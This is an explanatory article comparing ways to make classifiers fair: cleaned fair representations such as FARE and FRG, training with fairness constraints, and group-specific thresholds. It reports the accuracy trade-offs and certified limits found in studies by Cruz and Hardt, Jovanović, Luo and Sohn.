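A credit bureau could give each customer the original records instead of cleaned data. The customer can then build a fairness constraint into its model's training, or train an ordinary model and apply a different approval threshold to each group. If the task is known and the customer is honest, either method usually loses less accuracy than cleaning the data does. Cleaning is worth the extra loss mainly when the bureau can't trust its customers and nobody can check all their models.

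| | One cleaned dataset | Constraint in each model's training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trustworthy | The producer | Every user | Every user |
| Who needs S | The producer, sometimes again for each new person | Each user, for the training records | Each user, for a labelled sample and for each new person |
| Work for a new task | Train an ordinary classifier on Z | Train another model with the constraint | Train an ordinary model and set its thresholds |
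| Accuracy lost | What fairness requires, plus useful details the encoder removed | Close to what fairness requires, if training goes well | Close to what fairness requires, if the model's scores are accurate |

In the two-coin example, neither alternative loses any accuracy, but with any encoder that hides the group, the two teams' accuracy losses add up to 50 percentage points.

### Changing decisions after training

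The loan team's original classifier approves 90% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in the first group, and 75% and 10% in the second. Suppose the bank has only these yes-or-no decisions and must satisfy equalized odds exactly. Its best option is to reject a random 14.5% of the people the classifier approved in the first group and approve a random 7.9% of those it rejected in the second. The bank then approves 77% of repayers and 17% of non-repayers in both groups, and accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

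If the regulator lets each of these rates differ between the groups by up to 0.05, the bank needs fewer random changes and can reach 82%. If the bank has a score for each applicant, it might do even better by moving the thresholds.

Comparing methods can mislead when they are allowed different gaps between groups. Suppose another method reaches 81% accuracy with a difference of 0.05. The bank gets 80% under exact equality but 82% when it is also allowed a difference of 0.05, so the other method looks better only if the bank is held to exact equality. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that earlier comparisons often held methods to different standards in this way. Popular software could set thresholds for exact equality but not for a chosen difference, so they wrote a program that could.

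They also found that researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models. A fairness method that uses boosted trees may beat thresholds applied to a logistic regression only because the trees predict better. Their remedy, unprocessing, removes a model's fairness constraint after training by choosing the most accurate threshold for each group.

For example, suppose model A is 85% accurate with a gap of 0.25, and model B, trained with a fairness constraint, is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 84%, the two models can be compared directly, and A has the better scores. One would then expect A to be at least as accurate as B when A's thresholds are adjusted to reduce its gap to 0.05.

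### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested this expectation on five census tasks, first with four racial groups and then with only the two largest, and on a medical survey of 49,075 people. In each of these 11 scenarios, they trained 1,000 models by running each of 20 methods with 50 different settings. The methods were four ordinary kinds of model and their combinations with five fairness methods. They measured unfairness as the larger of the two differences in equalized odds, not their sum.

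They then unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and set its thresholds to meet each permitted gap. On the test data, this single model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. This held in all 11 scenarios, although the intervals for the medical survey were wide.

The best model on every census task used boosted trees. On three of the five tasks, that model was trained with a fairness method, but this is weak evidence that fairness training improves scores. Only 50 of the 300 boosted-tree models for each task were trained without a fairness method, so the fairness-trained models had five times as many chances to come first.

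Theory also supports the result. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, setting thresholds on those scores is close to the best way to satisfy equalized odds. Boosted trees trained on large tables probably produce such scores. Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed exceptions in 2017, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. Scores for images and text may be further from the best possible, and Cruz and Hardt did not test them.

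Thresholds are also quick to calculate. This usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the validation data, while one of the constrained training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

The encoder that Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013 could make predictions very fair, but only with a large loss of accuracy. This result is weak evidence about newer encoders. Cruz and Hardt tested only two methods that clean the data. One removes correlation with the group, and the other is the AIF360 version of the 2013 encoder, which Cerrato and colleagues found to differ from the original. Cruz and Hardt also judged both methods by equalized odds on a single known task, although a task-agnostic encoder can control only demographic parity.

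### What thresholds can't do

The study is a strong argument against fair representations for a bank that has one known task, knows each applicant's group and wants to be fair. The bank can train the most accurate model available and choose the fairness level afterwards.

The argument is weaker for a credit bureau that doesn't trust the bank. The bank needs the original records to set thresholds, and it can change them later. Constrained training has the same weakness. After unprocessing, Cruz and Hardt's constrained models had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models on the census income task. The constraint left the underlying scores largely intact, so a dishonest bank could show the regulator a fair model and then unprocess it. The regulator would have to keep monitoring the bank's decisions.

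A bank that doesn't collect the sensitive attribute S, or isn't allowed to use it, can't apply group-specific thresholds, but it can still use data cleaned by an encoder such as FARE.

A fair representation limits discrimination only by users who can't get the original records or the sensitive attribute elsewhere. For example, a bank that learns applicants' sex from its own forms can approve all the men and none of the women, however well Z hides sex.

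Where those conditions hold, a fair representation, unlike either alternative, limits the demographic parity gap of every later classifier, including those for tasks nobody has thought of yet. The producer still has to establish that limit from a finite sample.

### FARE's certificate

With FARE, the decision-tree encoder of Jovanović and colleagues, the producer finds the best adversary by counting the people in each leaf. To allow for sampling error, the producer calculates the limit in three steps, each with its own share of a total 5% risk of error:

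1. Use the training data to estimate each group's share of the population, with a margin of error.
2. Use separate validation data to find the highest plausible share of each group in every leaf. This gives an upper limit on how well an adversary could do in that leaf.
3. Use the test data to estimate how common each leaf is and average the limits, again with a margin of error.

The result is an upper bound on the best adversary's balanced accuracy. Doubling this bound and subtracting one gives the certificate, which holds with at least 95% confidence. The certificate requires no assumptions about the data distribution or the user's choice of classifier.

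The margins depend heavily on how many people are in each leaf. If 60 of 100 people in a leaf belong to one group, the upper end of a standard 95% interval for the true share is 70%. With 6,000 of 10,000 people, it is 61%. FARE's margins are wider because the limits for all the leaves have to hold at once.

A classifier trained on one FARE representation of the Heritage Health data had 79.3% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 0.262, below the certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below the limit.

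The certificates were often much looser on transfer tasks. Jovanović and colleagues looked for the most accurate predictions for five kinds of insurance claim, first with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and then with a gap of at most 0.05.

| Claims code | Accuracy, gap up to 0.20 | Certified limit | Accuracy, gap up to 0.05 | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 79.3% | 0.73 | 78.7% | 0.57 |
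| NEUMENT | 73.2% | 0.72 | 72.1% | 0.43 |
| ARTHSPIN | 74.4% | 0.55 | 69.5% | 0.12 |
| METAB3 | 69.8% | 0.48 | 66.1% | 0.12 |
| MSC2a3 | 67.4% | 0.48 | 63.0% | 0.12 |

A limit of 0.73 offers little protection, since a user could still approve 80% of one group and 10% of the other. On the last three tasks, representations with a limit of 0.12 were 3.7 to 4.9 points less accurate than those with limits of about 0.5. For MSC2a3, an accuracy of 63.0% is barely better than that of a constant prediction, which was 61.9% accurate in Pouget and colleagues' version of the data.

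FARE's certificate reduced accuracy only under the looser limit on the measured gap. With a limit of 0.20, the best method without a certificate was 0.5 to 5.6 points more accurate than FARE. With a limit of 0.05, FARE was at least as accurate as any other method that could meet it.

### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE reports a limit on the gap after building the representation. FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees) lets the producer choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ, before training. If FRG can't meet these requirements, it reports that it found no solution.

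The first version, from *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, limited the mutual information between Z and S. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.20 on Adult, it had to keep an upper bound on this information below 0.0044 nats. The measured gap was near zero, much smaller than required, and the AUC was low. A practical version relaxed the limit to 0.32 nats for a target gap of 0.08. It usually met the target with an AUC comparable to other methods, but had no formal guarantee.

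In the 2025 version, Luo and colleagues replaced the information limit with a separate adversary:

1. Set aside 10% of the training records for a final test.
2. On the other 90%, train an encoder to preserve the records while keeping the estimated worst gap below ε, with a safety margin.
3. On the same 90%, train a new adversary to predict S from the finished representation.
4. Measure the adversary's gap on the records set aside and add a margin for sampling error. Release the encoder only if the total is at most ε.

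The adversary's gap equals the absolute covariance between its predictions and S, divided by the variance of S. For the original loan classifier, the absolute covariance is 0.065 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the gap of 0.26. An adversary that maximises the absolute covariance therefore also maximises the gap.

Suppose ε is 0.10, δ is 10%, and the final test has 1,000 people from each group. If the adversary predicts "first group" for 54% of the first group and 48% of the second, the gap is 0.06. Adding the margin of about 0.037 gives 0.097, which is below ε, so the encoder passes. With the same gap but only 500 people from each group, the margin would be about 0.052, the total would be 0.112, and the encoder would fail. The producer can't keep trying other encoders on the same records, because one would eventually pass by luck.

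### FRG's results

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three datasets, training each method on 20 random samples with δ set to 10%. On Adult and Heritage Health, the sensitive attribute was gender and the limits ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. On Income, a set of Californian census records, the sensitive attribute was marital status, which had five categories, and the limits ranged from 0.16 to 0.48.

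FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs on every dataset and found a solution at least 90% of the time. Its trade-off between AUC and the demographic parity gap was the best on Adult and comparable to the best on Health and Income. FARE also reliably stayed within the limit, but FRG tended to have a higher AUC, especially when the limit was small. FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap the producer wanted.

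Some of the other methods had better trade-offs on the intended task but broke the limit when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute. These included FCRL on Health and CFAIR, a 2020 method by Han Zhao and colleagues, on both Health and Income. Their good trade-offs were measured on predicting illness or income, and a user who wanted to separate the groups could still do so. Several methods also met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data for the same task, so even a user who kept to that task could not rely on the limit.

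Training FRG with labels for the first task improved its results only slightly on Adult and Health, which is encouraging for a producer without labels. Luo and colleagues suggest that training with labels makes Z more predictive but also more informative about the group, so the fairness limit cancels much of the benefit.

Very strict fairness limits can make a representation almost useless. On Adult, with ε at 0.035 and δ at 1%, FRG had a measured gap of 0.02 and an AUC of 0.59, compared with about 0.88 or more for ordinary models. With larger safety margins during training, FRG's AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. With much smaller margins, it found no solution in any run.

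Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, because a method that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%. The proof doesn't confirm it either, because it assumes the best possible adversary, and FRG's adversary is only a trained neural network. FARE's guarantee doesn't depend on training a good adversary, so FARE is safer than FRG, although usually less accurate.

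### Both guarantees assume the same population

The certificates hold for new tasks, but only for people drawn from the same population as the producer's sample. Lechner and colleagues' impossibility result implies that the certificates can fail if the distribution of records within the groups changes.

If a bureau expands to another region and its encoder fails an audit there, the bureau has to build another encoder, and every customer has to retrain its classifier on the new representation. A bank that uses thresholds faces the same risk when its population changes, but it can recalculate the thresholds quickly once it has a new labelled sample.

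### Cleaning data for one task and many models

The January 2026 proposal by Sohn and colleagues is a compromise for cases in which the task is known but the users' models are not. They start from the observation that hiding the group from the whole record is stricter than making one prediction fair. They measure dependence by the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. For a prediction u calculated from the record X, and the group S,

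correlation of u(X) with S ≤ correlation of X with S

In the two-coin example, the full record has a correlation of 1 with the group, while each team's prediction has a correlation of 0.

The method alters the records only as much as one prediction requires. One neural network learns to make that prediction from the altered records, without any fairness penalty, as an ordinary user's model would. A second network learns how to alter the records so that the prediction stays accurate but depends less on the group. The producer limits how far each column may change and then distributes the altered data, which users can use to train other kinds of models.

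Sohn and colleagues tested their data-cleaning method with five kinds of downstream model, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, on Adult and two census tasks. Over five runs, it generally had a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the four other data-cleaning methods. Its accuracy and fairness also varied less between downstream models than those of its main competitor, FairRR, which changes labels and did badly with nearest-neighbour models.

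The loss could still be substantial. A neural network predicting public health coverage had an AUC of 0.725 on the original data. As the producer allowed larger changes to the records, the AUC fell to 0.715, 0.674 and then 0.658, a loss of about 30% of the network's original advantage over chance. A random forest's AUC went from 0.727 to 0.731, 0.706 and 0.678. When the method could also alter the training labels, the network's reported AUC rose as high as 0.804. However, Sohn and colleagues calculated that figure with altered test labels, so it doesn't mean the network predicted real outcomes better.

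A test on celebrity photographs shows why the producer should prepare for different models. The task was to detect blond hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. An earlier method, FAAP, changes images to make one fixed model fairer. It lowered that model's unfairness score by 0.190 but didn't help a smaller network trained on the changed images. Sohn and colleagues' method lowered the smaller network's score of 0.342 by 0.229, and its AUC dropped only from 0.981 to 0.973.

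Constrained training balanced accuracy and fairness slightly better than a method that alters the data. But altering the data also works for a company that can't change its training software, or whose departments predict the same outcome with different models. Whoever alters the data needs labels for that outcome, and must know each new person's group to alter that person's record.

This kind of cleaning limits what the intended prediction reveals about the group, not what the whole record reveals. Sohn and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it protects people whatever the user's ethics or skill. In the two-coin example, the method would not need to change anything for the first team, so a dishonest user could still recover everyone's group.
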